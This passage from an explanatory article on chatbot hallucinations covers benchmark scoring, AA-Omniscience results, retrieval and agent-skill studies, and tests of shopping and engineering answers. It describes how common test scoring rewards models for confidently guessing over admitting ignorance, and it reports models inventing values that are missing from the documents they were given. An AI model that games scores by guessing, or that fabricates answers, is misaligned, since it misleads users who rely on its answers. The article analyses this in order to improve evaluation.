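| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Some exams use similar penalties, including India's JEE for engineering students and, in earlier years, the American SAT. If the returns and lost time from a wrong memory module outweigh the savings from a right recommendation three to one, the buyer should want an answer only when the model is at least 75 percent confident. For a fuse rating, a threshold of 99 percent might be more sensible, which means a penalty of 99 for a wrong answer.

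Kalai and colleagues want these penalties added to the major tests that developers compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test would have little influence if ten others kept rewarding guesses. They also want the instructions to state the threshold. One model can then be the best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers, whereas developers have to choose a single compromise if the penalty is hidden.

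### Objections to the incentive argument

The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but it doesn't show that these tests cause chatbots to guess. A leaderboard score differs from the reward a developer uses in training. The direct test would have been to train copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare them, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. For the first half of the theory, they refer to a follow-up study by Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns (2025) of how hallucinations relate to singletons and calibration.

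The remedy also requires a model to have a usable estimate of its confidence and to act on it. In the birthday example, explicitly instructing DeepSeek-V3 to answer only if it knew did not help. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can adjust to a stated confidence threshold.

The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also miss distinctions that matter to a buyer. A battery capacity that is off by 1 percent counts as wrong, just like one that is off by half. Some answers can't be graded from the question's wording alone, because missing context changes the correct answer. The researchers' example is a question about phones from a user who meant landlines. The same problem arises when someone asks about "the 5090" but has the laptop version.

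The habit of reporting right-or-wrong scores has been slow to change. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. A year after their paper, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra with scores that included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two tests that the paper had listed as giving no credit for "I don't know."

### A test that subtracts points for wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a test from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, does penalize errors. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Artificial Analysis kept those that were hard for leading models. The models answer without search or other tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

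Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Version numbers and similar identifiers must match exactly, so if the right answer is NumPy 1.5.0 (a version of a Python library), "1.5" is marked wrong. This strictness makes the test a fairly good proxy for questions about technical specifications, although it has few questions about new products. Fewer than 2 percent of the original questions had answers that first became available in 2025.

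Write $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for the number of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. The three main measures are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score subtracts one point per error, so it corresponds to a threshold of $t=0.5$. The instructions don't state this threshold, so the test adopts only part of the remedy. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers and gives the share of the remaining responses that were wrong. PhantomBench's "hallucination rate" divides by all questions, so the two rates can't be compared.

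### What recent models do when they don't know

On November 1, 2026, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, its predecessor Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68 percent. Its net score was 46. For every 100 questions, it therefore gave 68 right answers and 68 − 46 = 22 wrong ones. It missed 32 questions in total, so its hallucination rate was 22/32, or about 69 percent. (Both published figures are whole numbers, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65 to 73 percent.)

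The 69 percent covers only the questions that Fable didn't answer correctly. On those, it guessed wrongly about twice as often as it abstained or gave a partial answer. Overall, it gave at least 90 answers per 100 questions, and 22 of them were wrong, so a user who received an answer had a little less than a one-in-four chance of getting a wrong one. The chance should be much lower on ordinary questions about popular products, because the test leaves out easy questions.

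Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, had a hallucination rate of 4 percent. Artificial Analysis names only the top three models on each measure, and Argon was not among them for net score, so its net score was at most 46. Together, these figures put its accuracy below about 49 percent. Per 100 questions, Argon gave at least 19 fewer correct answers than Fable, but no more than about 4 wrong ones.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best net score, 54. Its hallucination rate was 11 percent, which implies that it answered about 59 percent of questions correctly and fewer than 5 percent incorrectly. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 48. It was not among the three most accurate models at that setting, so its accuracy was at most about 66 percent and its hallucination rate was at most about 53 percent.

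Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer costs. The table applies different penalties to the same responses.

| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | about 5 | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable scores higher than Carbon when wrong answers carry no penalty. At the 75 percent threshold, which sets a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, Fable's errors cancel almost all the credit for its correct answers, while Carbon loses only 14 points. Fable might have abstained more often if its instructions had stated that penalty, but most people who ask a chatbot about a part don't state one.

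### The change since November 2025

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article in which Artificial Analysis launched its test of 36 models, notes that the most accurate models tended to guess instead of abstaining. GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39 percent, but had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus.

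As of April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but a net score of 20. In early September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

In the following table, the wrong answers are calculated from the published figures. So are GPT-5's net score, the hallucination rates of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1, and Carbon's accuracy.

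| Date and version | Model | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, original | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | −10 | 49 | 81% |
| November 2025, original | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 4.8 | 31 | 48% |
| April 2026, original | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37 | 86% |
| September 2026, original | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24 | 73% |
| November 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 46 | 22 | 69% |
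| November 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 54 | 5 | 11% |

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in version 1.1, introduced in October 2026. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new set, though Fable 5.1 gained three points. The high scores on version 1.1 suggest that earlier progress did not come mainly from training on the published questions.

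On the original questions alone, Fable 5.1 gave 24 wrong answers, about half of the 49 that GPT-5 gave ten months earlier. Roughly nine tenths of that drop came from greater knowledge and the rest from more frequent abstention. Fable missed 33 questions, and at GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81 percent, about 27 of those misses would have been wrong answers.

In November 2025, according to Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate at 26 percent. Gemini's rate was therefore about 80 percent or higher. A year later, two of Google's models had the lowest rates on a new set of questions. A model can therefore be highly capable without guessing on most of the questions it can't answer.

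### Why knowledge and abstention can move separately

Accuracy depends mostly on what a model can recall, while the hallucination rate depends on whether it guesses or abstains when it can't recall the answer. Among models with published sizes, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. When Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, its accuracy was only 16 percent. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests it is very small, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. A model that abstained from every question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero, and that score would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch.

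A hypothetical example shows how much a model's threshold for answering matters. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 95 percent chance of being right on each of 50, a 50 percent chance on each of 20, and a 10 percent chance on each of the other 30. The rows below differ only in how confident the model must be before it answers.

| Answers when its confidence is at least | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
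|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.5 | 39.5 | 21 | 100% |
| 40% | 57.5 | 12.5 | 45 | 29% |
| 75% | 47.5 | 2.5 | 45 | 5% |

Raising the threshold from 40 to 75 percent cuts the wrong answers by four fifths and loses ten right ones. The net score stays the same because the questions in between add as many right answers as wrong ones. Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon may differ partly in their thresholds, although they surely differ in knowledge too. Post-training can move the threshold on its own, as it can with unfamiliar names.

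The hallucination rate can also make a model look worse when it knows more. If Fable 5.1 turned one abstention in every 100 questions into a right answer, its accuracy would rise to 69 percent. It would still give 22 wrong answers, but out of 31 questions it didn't answer correctly instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise from 69 to 71 percent. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is a better guide to how often a model misleads people, and the hallucination rate is better for comparing how models handle gaps in their knowledge.

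This quirk matters because Artificial Analysis now includes the measure in its overall Intelligence Index, which gives 10 percent weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent to one minus the hallucination rate. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's figures, an additional answer improves the index if its chance of being right is above roughly 59 percent, a reasonable threshold. For a model with Fable 5.1's figures, even an additional right answer would lower the index very slightly. The index is still a step toward what Kalai and colleagues proposed, since it penalizes guessing in a ranking that developers care about. But it also gives 10 percent weight to HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that gives no credit for abstaining.

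### OpenAI's hallucination figures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own figures look far better than those from AA-Omniscience. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported a rate of 4.2 percent for the model on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figures probably measure how often a model makes false statements about its own capabilities and available tools, rather than how well it knows products. The announcement reports that Astra was a third as likely as Sol to make such statements in a test. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, which is consistent with that result, but OpenAI does not say the figures come from the same test. Such a test would count a false claim to have opened a file, but not a wrong cache size.

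The numbers also changed during the launch. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, that archived copies of the announcement from the early afternoon listed 4.2 percent for Astra. A copy from 5:20 p.m. listed 2 percent for Astra and 9.4 percent for Sol, down from 12.2. Both figures were back at their original values by the next evening. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and test setup, and that it had made corrections so the numbers would reflect the available models as well as possible.

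A change of a few points is minor for a score of 60 percent, but it is as large as Astra's entire score of 4.2 percent. The revision also changed the comparison with Sol from about three times fewer hallucinations to almost five times fewer, and then back. Stanford University researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the model's technical document gave barely any details about the test, not even the number of items. If there were 200 items, 4.2 percent would be about eight false statements and 2 percent would be four, a difference that could be due to chance. With 10,000 items, the same change would be hard to attribute to chance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, considered such late changes normal but wanted companies to report what had changed in the test.

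Astra's result on AA-Omniscience is more informative for questions about products, although the leaderboard summary does not list its hallucination rate. In September 2026, Astra had a net score of 44. It was outside the top three for accuracy, where third place stood at 65 percent, and outside the three lowest hallucination rates, the highest of which was 13 percent. Together, these Artificial Analysis figures put Astra's hallucination rate between 13 and roughly 60 percent.

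## What web search and supplied documents correct

AA-Omniscience tests models without search, but many chatbots can look up a specification before they answer. Retrieval can correct an old price or reveal a product launched after the knowledge cutoff, but only if the model searches, finds the right page and reports its contents accurately.

### Five steps from question to answer

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant which Python package to install for Google's Gemini models. The current package is google-genai. The older google-generativeai is now a legacy product, but Google warns in its documentation that coding assistants often suggest it because their training data ends at a fixed date. An assistant with a search tool goes through five steps to answer, and each can fail.

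| Step | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to search | It searches because package names change | It answers "google-generativeai" from stored knowledge |
| Writing the query | "current Python package for Gemini" | "install google-generativeai" |
| Finding the right page | Google's current documentation | A tutorial from 2024 |
| Reading the right row | Python: google-genai | JavaScript: @google/genai |
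| Preferring the page to stored knowledge | It writes code with google-genai | It reads the page, then writes code with the old package |

Let $s$ be the chance that the assistant searches, and $m$ the chance that it is right when it doesn't. Let $r_2$ to $r_5$ be the chances that each later step succeeds when the earlier ones have. If a failure at any later step leads to a wrong answer, then

$$P(\text{right})=s\,r_2r_3r_4r_5+(1-s)\,m$$

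Suppose an assistant searches for half of the questions it gets. When it searches, it must then get four later steps right, and it succeeds at each 95 percent of the time. When it doesn't search, it is right 20 percent of the time. Overall, it would answer about 51 percent of questions correctly. Raising the four later steps to 99 percent would bring that to 58 percent, while searching every time would bring it to 81 percent.

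The first step is also hard to improve because nothing apparent prompts a confidently wrong model to search. An unfamiliar product name may activate the kind of "unknown" signal that Ferrando and colleagues found. But the question about Gemini contains no unfamiliar name, and the training data contains many answers naming a package that used to be correct. A model that searches only when its confidence is low will answer this question without searching.

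### Documentation that the agent never opened

Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested an agent on Next.js 16 features that were too new for the models' training data (*AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*). The agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, had access to the documentation as a "skill", a package of instructions and files it could open when needed. It never opened the skill in 56 percent of cases.

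| Documentation available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Skill | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index of the documentation, always in the model's input | 100% |

The index is an 8-kilobyte list of where to find each documentation page. Vercel put it in AGENTS.md, a project file that the software adds to the model's input at every turn. The agent still has to open the pages, but it no longer has to work out that documentation might help. The index also includes an instruction to rely on retrieved text over training, and Vercel did not report testing the list without that instruction.

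The wording of the instruction to use the skill affected how well the agent worked. When Vercel told the agent that it must open the skill, the agent copied patterns from the documentation and overlooked parts of the project. In one task, it wrote a web page correctly but missed a required change to a configuration file. When told to explore the project first and then open the skill, it got both right.

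The test was small, with probably 19 tasks, since every pass rate Vercel gives matches a whole number of nineteenths. Oddly, the agent opened the skill in 44 percent of cases without any gain, perhaps because it mostly did so on tasks it would have passed anyway. The result is a little more credible because Vercel had expected skills to win.

### Google's test of a short file

Google got a much larger gain from a skill in March 2026. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a short file that Google DeepMind wrote for agents that program with the Gemini API, the interface through which other software uses Gemini. The file summarizes the API's features, names the current models and the current software kit for each programming language, gives basic sample code for each kit, and links to the documentation.

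The test used 117 prompts asking for Python or TypeScript code that uses Gemini, for example to build a chatbot or process documents. In the plain condition, the model received only the prompt. In the other, it also received the system instruction from Google's command-line coding tool and two tools of its own, one for opening the skill and one for downloading documentation pages. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old software kits.

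Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 28.2 percent (33 of 117 prompts) without the Gemini API Agent Skill and 96.6 percent (113 prompts) with it, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each scored 6.8 percent without the skill, using an old kit in 109 of 117 answers. They also reached high scores with it.

The older Gemini 2.5 models gained far less, which Schmid and McDonald attribute to weaker reasoning. That is plausible, because the model has to recognize that the skill applies, open its file, and then write code that differs from most of the examples in its training data. But their results don't show which of these steps the 2.5 models failed at. Keeping the file permanently in the input, as Vercel did, might have closed much of the gap if the models never opened it, but would have helped much less if they opened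 it and wrote the old code anyway.

Some of the remaining failures came from prompts that asked for Gemini 2.0 models by name. Every model failed one prompt in which a user of "gemini 2.0 flash" asked how to get a long answer in one piece instead of in chunks. The old model name may have made the models more likely to use the old kit. A user who mentions an outdated product can therefore get outdated advice even when the model has the current documentation.

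### What a test by the file's makers can show

Google's developers wrote the file, chose the prompts and set the pass mark. The file names the current kits, and the test checks whether the answer avoids the old ones, so the model is given the information it needs to pass. The test is still useful, because the 2.5 models did much worse with the same file. The gain of 80 prompts out of 117 is also far too large to be chance.

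Passing the test does not show that the code works, because a program that loads google-genai and then calls a function that doesn't exist would pass. Vercel's tests were stricter because they also checked whether the code built and behaved correctly. Google's two conditions also differ in more than the skill file. A fairer baseline would have included the same system instruction and download tool without the skill file, to separate the effect of the file from the effect of access to the documentation.

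Newer models depend less on the file. According to the talk reproduced by Conffab, Gemini 3.5 Flash passes more than 70 percent of the prompts without the file because of a later knowledge cutoff and fine-tuning, but it still needs the file to reach 90 percent.

A supplied file can also go out of date. Schmid and McDonald note that users have to update skills by hand, so old copies could do more harm than good. A later version of Google's file, in skills.sh's *gemini-api-dev* (2026), includes the instruction "These rules override your training data. Your knowledge is outdated." This is good advice while the file is newer than the model. If a programmer leaves the file in a project for two years, the same instruction will push a newer model to replace correct names with old ones.

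Google's documentation now also recommends putting a few permanent rules in AGENTS.md. Under these rules, the agent must consult the online documentation before it writes Gemini code and must never use google-generativeai. Rules that point to a live page should stay accurate longer than a copied list of models.

### Finding the page and reading the right row

A model's mistake can end up in its search query. If the assistant searches for "google-generativeai install", it will find accurate instructions for the wrong package. Something similar may have happened in 2023, when Bing Chat answered a question about two invented processors with a page about two real ones.

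A model answers much less accurately when a search finds the wrong page. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) gave a small standard model Wikipedia passages to answer from. Its F1 score was 86.1 when the passages included the one with the answer, and 54.3 when they didn't.

Even with the right page, a chatbot can give a wrong value if the answer is in a table. A retrieval system typically cuts a document into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Sobhan and Haque (2025) explain in *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* that this process loses a table's borders, so the model can't tell which value belongs under which heading.

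A table comparing the desktop and laptop versions of the GeForce RTX 5090 might reach the model as "Memory 32 GB 24 GB", with the column headings in a different chunk of the document. A model asked about the laptop version would have the right page and both numbers, but nothing in the text it received would show which number applies.

Sobhan and Haque address this by having a language model rewrite each table row as a sentence before the system splits the document. A sentence such as "The RTX 5090 Laptop GPU has 24 GB of memory" stays intact wherever the splits fall. Their system answered questions about tables better than ordinary systems did. On two measures, language models graded 94 and 96 percent of its statements as faithful to the retrieved text, but they would give the same grade to a statement that repeated a mistake from a rewritten sentence.

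The format of a document also matters for circuit boards. *PCB-QA* (Srinivasan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests four models on 480 yes-or-no questions about eight open-source board designs, including a farming robot and a Bitcoin wallet. A third of the questions concern connections, such as whether component U1 connects to ground, a third concern values in component datasheets, and the rest concern simulated voltages and currents. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, answered 93 percent correctly when given the design as JSON, a structured text format.

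On a quarter of the questions, the researchers compared three formats with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano.

| Format of the design | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers found |
|---|---|---|
| PDF drawing | 43% | 17% |
| Files from the design software | 55% | 29% |
| JSON | 88% | 84% |

With the PDF, the model gave the wrong answer to most questions whose correct answer was "yes", effectively denying connections and values that existed. When it did say "yes", it was nearly always right. The published scores imply that "yes" was correct for about two thirds of these questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 Nano with either of the first two formats.

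The comparison exaggerates the effect of the format because the JSON version includes the results of a circuit simulation, while the files from the design software contain only the input for one. The model could therefore read voltages from the JSON but would have had to work them out from the design files. A user with a similar question would probably do better to paste the relevant text from a design or datasheet than to upload a drawing of it.

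### When sources disagree

A model that has read the right value still has to use it instead of the one it learned in training. Recent models often do. Gemini 3 accepted the date after a search, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used the current kits in nearly all its answers once it had Google's file.

What a model learned in training can still influence which of several pages it relies on. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) cites earlier research in which models favored texts that agreed with their training. In the Gemini example, a model could therefore rely on an old tutorial that matches its training rather than on Google's current documentation, which contradicts that training.

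Their own experiment removes stored knowledge from the problem by setting two supplied texts against each other. It uses fictional people, places, companies and products, about which no model can have learned anything. Each of 13 open models saw two tables that differed in one value, such as a budget, and had to choose between the values. The researchers then named a fictional source for each table and measured the change in the probability of choosing value A:

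$$\text{preference}=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources})$$

If a model gives A a probability of 50 percent without sources and 65 percent when A comes from a newspaper and B from a social media user, its preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair of tables in both orders because models also tend to favor one position in the order.

All 13 models preferred a value with a named source to one without. Overall, they favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. But repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. This is worrying for product questions, because shops copy specifications from each other, and a wrong memory limit on ten shop pages could outweigh the correct one on a single datasheet. The experiment didn't include manufacturers as sources, so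 it doesn't show how much weight models give them.

Most of the models also rarely abstained when given the option. When two tables contradict each other and no sources are given, the sensible reply is that the question can't be answered. The three OLMo 2 models gave that reply an average probability of 1 percent or less, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave it 59 percent. A model that behaves like OLMo 2 would choose one of two conflicting prices and might not mention the other. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent, and the models kept at least 72.5 percent of their original preferences between sources.

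### Values that the document does not contain

Datasheets omit some specifications. If a buyer asks for the maximum operating altitude of a network switch and the manufacturer doesn't publish one, the model should say that the datasheet doesn't list it.

Roig (2026) tested this in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* with 35 open models and 172 billion tokens of text, nearly all of it input. Templates turn a database of made-up facts into documents, so the correct answer to every question is known without human or AI graders. Some questions are traps that ask about something absent from all the documents, or about a field missing from a particular document. The fabrication rate is the share of trap questions a model gets wrong, typically by giving a specific answer.

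| Length of the documents | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 1.19% | 7 of 35 |
| 128,000 tokens | 3.19% | 5 of 26 |
| 200,000 tokens | 10.25% | 0 of 11 |

At 32,000 tokens, roughly 24,000 English words, the median model invented an answer to about a quarter of the trap questions, counting only each model's best result across several settings. If one in 20 questions about a datasheet asks for a missing value, such a model would invent a value about once in 80 questions.

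The best model at the two shorter lengths, GLM 4.5, was not tested at the longest, so the last row partly reflects a different set of models. But rates also rose within individual models. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7 percent at 32,000 tokens to about 70 percent at 200,000. A user who needs one value is therefore better off supplying the relevant datasheet than the manufacturer's whole catalog.

In Roig's tests, finding facts and declining to invent them were separate skills. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90 percent of the questions whose answer was in a single document, but it invented answers to 53 percent of the trap questions. A buyer who confirms a few values against the datasheet has learned little about what the model will do when a value is missing. Roig tested only open models, the newest of which, such as GLM 4.7, are about a year old, so the leading commercial models may do better.

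### The same models with and without search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without web search on questions chosen to be difficult. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim.

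A language model then checks a sample of the claims by opening the cited sources. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support them. In programming, it is the share of answers with at least one invented package, version, import or function call.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
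| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search cut the average error rate by half for Claude Opus 4.5 and by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Each model did slightly worse with search in one subject, but those differences are small enough to be due to chance.

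On the research questions, the researchers counted invented or wrong references separately from claims that the cited source didn't support. With search, Opus's rate of bad references fell from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1 to 6.4 percent. Unsupported claims were harder to eliminate, falling from 83.9 to 29.5 percent for Opus but only from 73.8 to 51.6 percent for GPT-5.2. So a working link to a real source is weak evidence that the source contains the claim.

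Part of the problem was that many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Many manufacturers publish datasheets as PDFs too, so a chatbot may find and cite the right datasheet without reading it.

A buyer should expect much lower rates than these for a simple product question. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong page for it. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 88 percent of decisions about content, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5 percent. Search comes close to solving the problem for short factual questions with one answer. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reaches 95.1 percent on SimpleQA, a test of such questions. A question about a phone's price is closer to those in SimpleQA, while a question about which of four industrial sensors suits a machine is closer to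 those in HalluHard. Both models in the table date from 2025.

In a separate test without long answers, the models tended to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers, but guessed more often about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some traces in the training data, which lead the models to guess. An industrial part with one datasheet online would leave similar traces, so a model should search when asked about it.

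Mistakes can also spread within a conversation. Between 3 and 20 percent of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. Each new answer depends on the whole conversation, so an early error becomes part of the supplied text. Someone who catches a chatbot using the wrong part number may do better to start a new conversation than to correct the error.

### Models trained to store few facts

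If stored knowledge goes out of date and discourages searching, developers could try to train models that have less of it. Cohen and colleagues did this by using a program to replace the names of people, places, companies, products and other entities in the pre-training text with placeholders. "The iPhone was developed by Apple" becomes something like "Product42 was developed by Organization7". The model still learns grammar and general reasoning, but not which facts belong to which names. When someone uses the model, the software replaces the names in the question and the documents in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

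The researchers trained pairs of small models that differed only in the masking, and fine-tuned both on each test's training questions. The results below are for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The first row comes from SQuAD, a reading test, given here without its documents. The other rows come from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| | Ordinary training | Masked names |
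|---|---|---|
| Right answers without documents | 24.7% | 1.1% |
| Score with passages from Wikipedia | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Abstentions with passages from Wikipedia | 11% | 19% |
| Questions on which the model chose to search | 41% | 56% |
| Answers without support in the evidence | 21.5% | 13.2% |

The masked model, with its stored facts removed, used documents better, searched more often and gave fewer unsupported answers. But it did not search on 44 percent of the questions, even though it could recall almost nothing. A developer who wants a model to look up every price would therefore still have to train it to search or have the software search automatically.

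The main drawback is that a masked model can recall almost no facts, so it would have to look up even the capital of France. Cohen and colleagues expect ordinary models to keep an advantage when a search fails or good documents aren't available, and for stable facts that rarely need checking.

This loss of recall may be partly avoidable. Continuing an ordinary model's training on masked text raised its average score on factual questions with documents from 43.1 to 46.8, compared with 48.1 for a model trained on masked text from the start. Its recall without documents fell only from 34.1 to 28.5 percent, while the fully masked model recalled just 2.9 percent. The ordinary model gained most of the benefit and kept most of its recall, which suggests that practice in relying on the text matters more than having no facts to fall back on. Nobody knows yet whether this holds for large models, since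 the biggest in the study had 3 billion parameters.

Masking could also cause new problems with product names. The software generally gives different placeholders to different forms of the same name, such as "Barack Obama" and "President Obama". If a question uses "7950X3D" and a datasheet uses "AMD Ryzen 9 7950X3D", the two names could get different placeholders, and the model would then be unable to identify them as the same processor.

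## Reliability in shopping, engineering and programming help

People who use a chatbot for a purchase or a repair usually need several correct facts at once, so they can run into any of the errors described so far. In September 2026, Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, published a test that closely resembles everyday use.

### Shopping questions and the 86 percent figure

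Product.ai asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity 220 questions about products such as laptops, TVs, mattresses and robot vacuums. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that the company tested free and paid versions and asked each question five times, which produced 8,794 answers. On 86 percent of the questions, the answers repeatedly contradicted each other on an easily checked detail. This happened on 75 percent of simple factual questions and 97 percent of questions comparing two products.

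Cawley (2026), in *Study*, covered the result under a headline stating that AI shopping assistants are wrong 86 percent of the time. That is a misreading, because the 86 percent counts questions on which answers disagreed. With a free and a paid version of four chatbots, each question had about 40 answers, and a few wrong ones are enough to create a conflict. Suppose each of the eight versions independently makes a repeated mistake on 22 percent of questions and otherwise gives the right answer. The share of questions with at least one mistaken version is then

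$$1-(1-0.22)^8\approx 0.86$$

In this example, 78 percent of the answers are right. The chatbots read many of the same web pages, so real errors aren't independent, and the calculation only shows how far apart the two figures can be. The conflict rate can also miss errors, because if all eight versions quote the same outdated price, they are all wrong but don't conflict.

The price results measure accuracy more directly. Product.ai could verify 913 price answers, and 85 percent matched the current listed price. The other 137 or so were wrong by a median of $300. Cawley quotes the researchers as saying there was "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong." The errors look more like confusion between similar products than misremembered prices. A laptop with more memory can cost $300 more than the basic version, so a chatbot that confuses the two will give the price of the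 wrong one.

Gemini had the highest rate of what Product.ai calls costly errors, at 56 percent for the free version and 54 percent for the paid one. Claude's rate was 44 percent for the free version and 21 percent for the paid one. Paid ChatGPT had a rate of 17 percent and paid Perplexity 14 percent. The News International does not explain what makes an error costly, so these figures are more useful for ranking the services than for estimating a buyer's risk. Product.ai's business is checking product claims, so it benefits from evidence that chatbots get them wrong.

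### Different prices that are both right

A smaller study by BeSeenByAI, a company that helps websites get cited by AI systems, looked at why chatbots disagree about prices. The company chose 136 websites on which it had found no price and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, how much each brand cost. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports that 78.5 percent of the answers gave a price anyway. The chatbots gave different prices for about two in five of the sites where a comparison was possible, and the researchers checked all 38 of these cases by hand.

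| Reason for the difference | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong number for the right company | 10 |
| A different business with the same name | 6 |
| Different plans or billing periods | 17 |
| Practically the same figure | 4 |
| Error in the researchers' own data | 1 |

Only 16 of the 38 differences (42 percent) came from a clear chatbot mistake. The share is probably different for laptops, which have no billing periods but come in many configurations. The 17 mismatched plans can still mislead a buyer who compares one service's monthly price with another's annual price.

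Sellers cause part of the problem. BeSeenByAI examined 1,101 pricing pages and found that 32.8 percent showed no price to an automated reader. In about four in ten of these cases, the company had left the price out on purpose, for example to discuss it in a sales call. The other omissions were accidental. Some pages load the price with a script that runs in a browser but not in a simple page download, so a person sees the price but a chatbot may not. The chatbot may then take a figure from a review site. About a third of the chatbots' answers did not cite the brand's own website.

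The chatbots disagreed roughly one sixth as often where the price was clearly visible. BeSeenByAI ran the test only once and sells services to fix the problem it found.

### Engineering questions without a calculator

Engineers often need a value that no datasheet contains, because it depends on the particular installation. For *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) wrote 200 questions about electrical power networks and gave them to ten models, which could not search, look up documents or run code. Two of the researchers graded all 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them, and initially agreed on 97.9 percent.

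| Type of question | What counts as an error | Correct, all ten models | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | A value more than 2 percent off, or a decision that isn't the best one | 31% | 60% |
| Network layout | A missing or nonexistent connection | 30% | 70% |
| Operating limits | A missed violation, or a false alarm | 22% | 62.5% |
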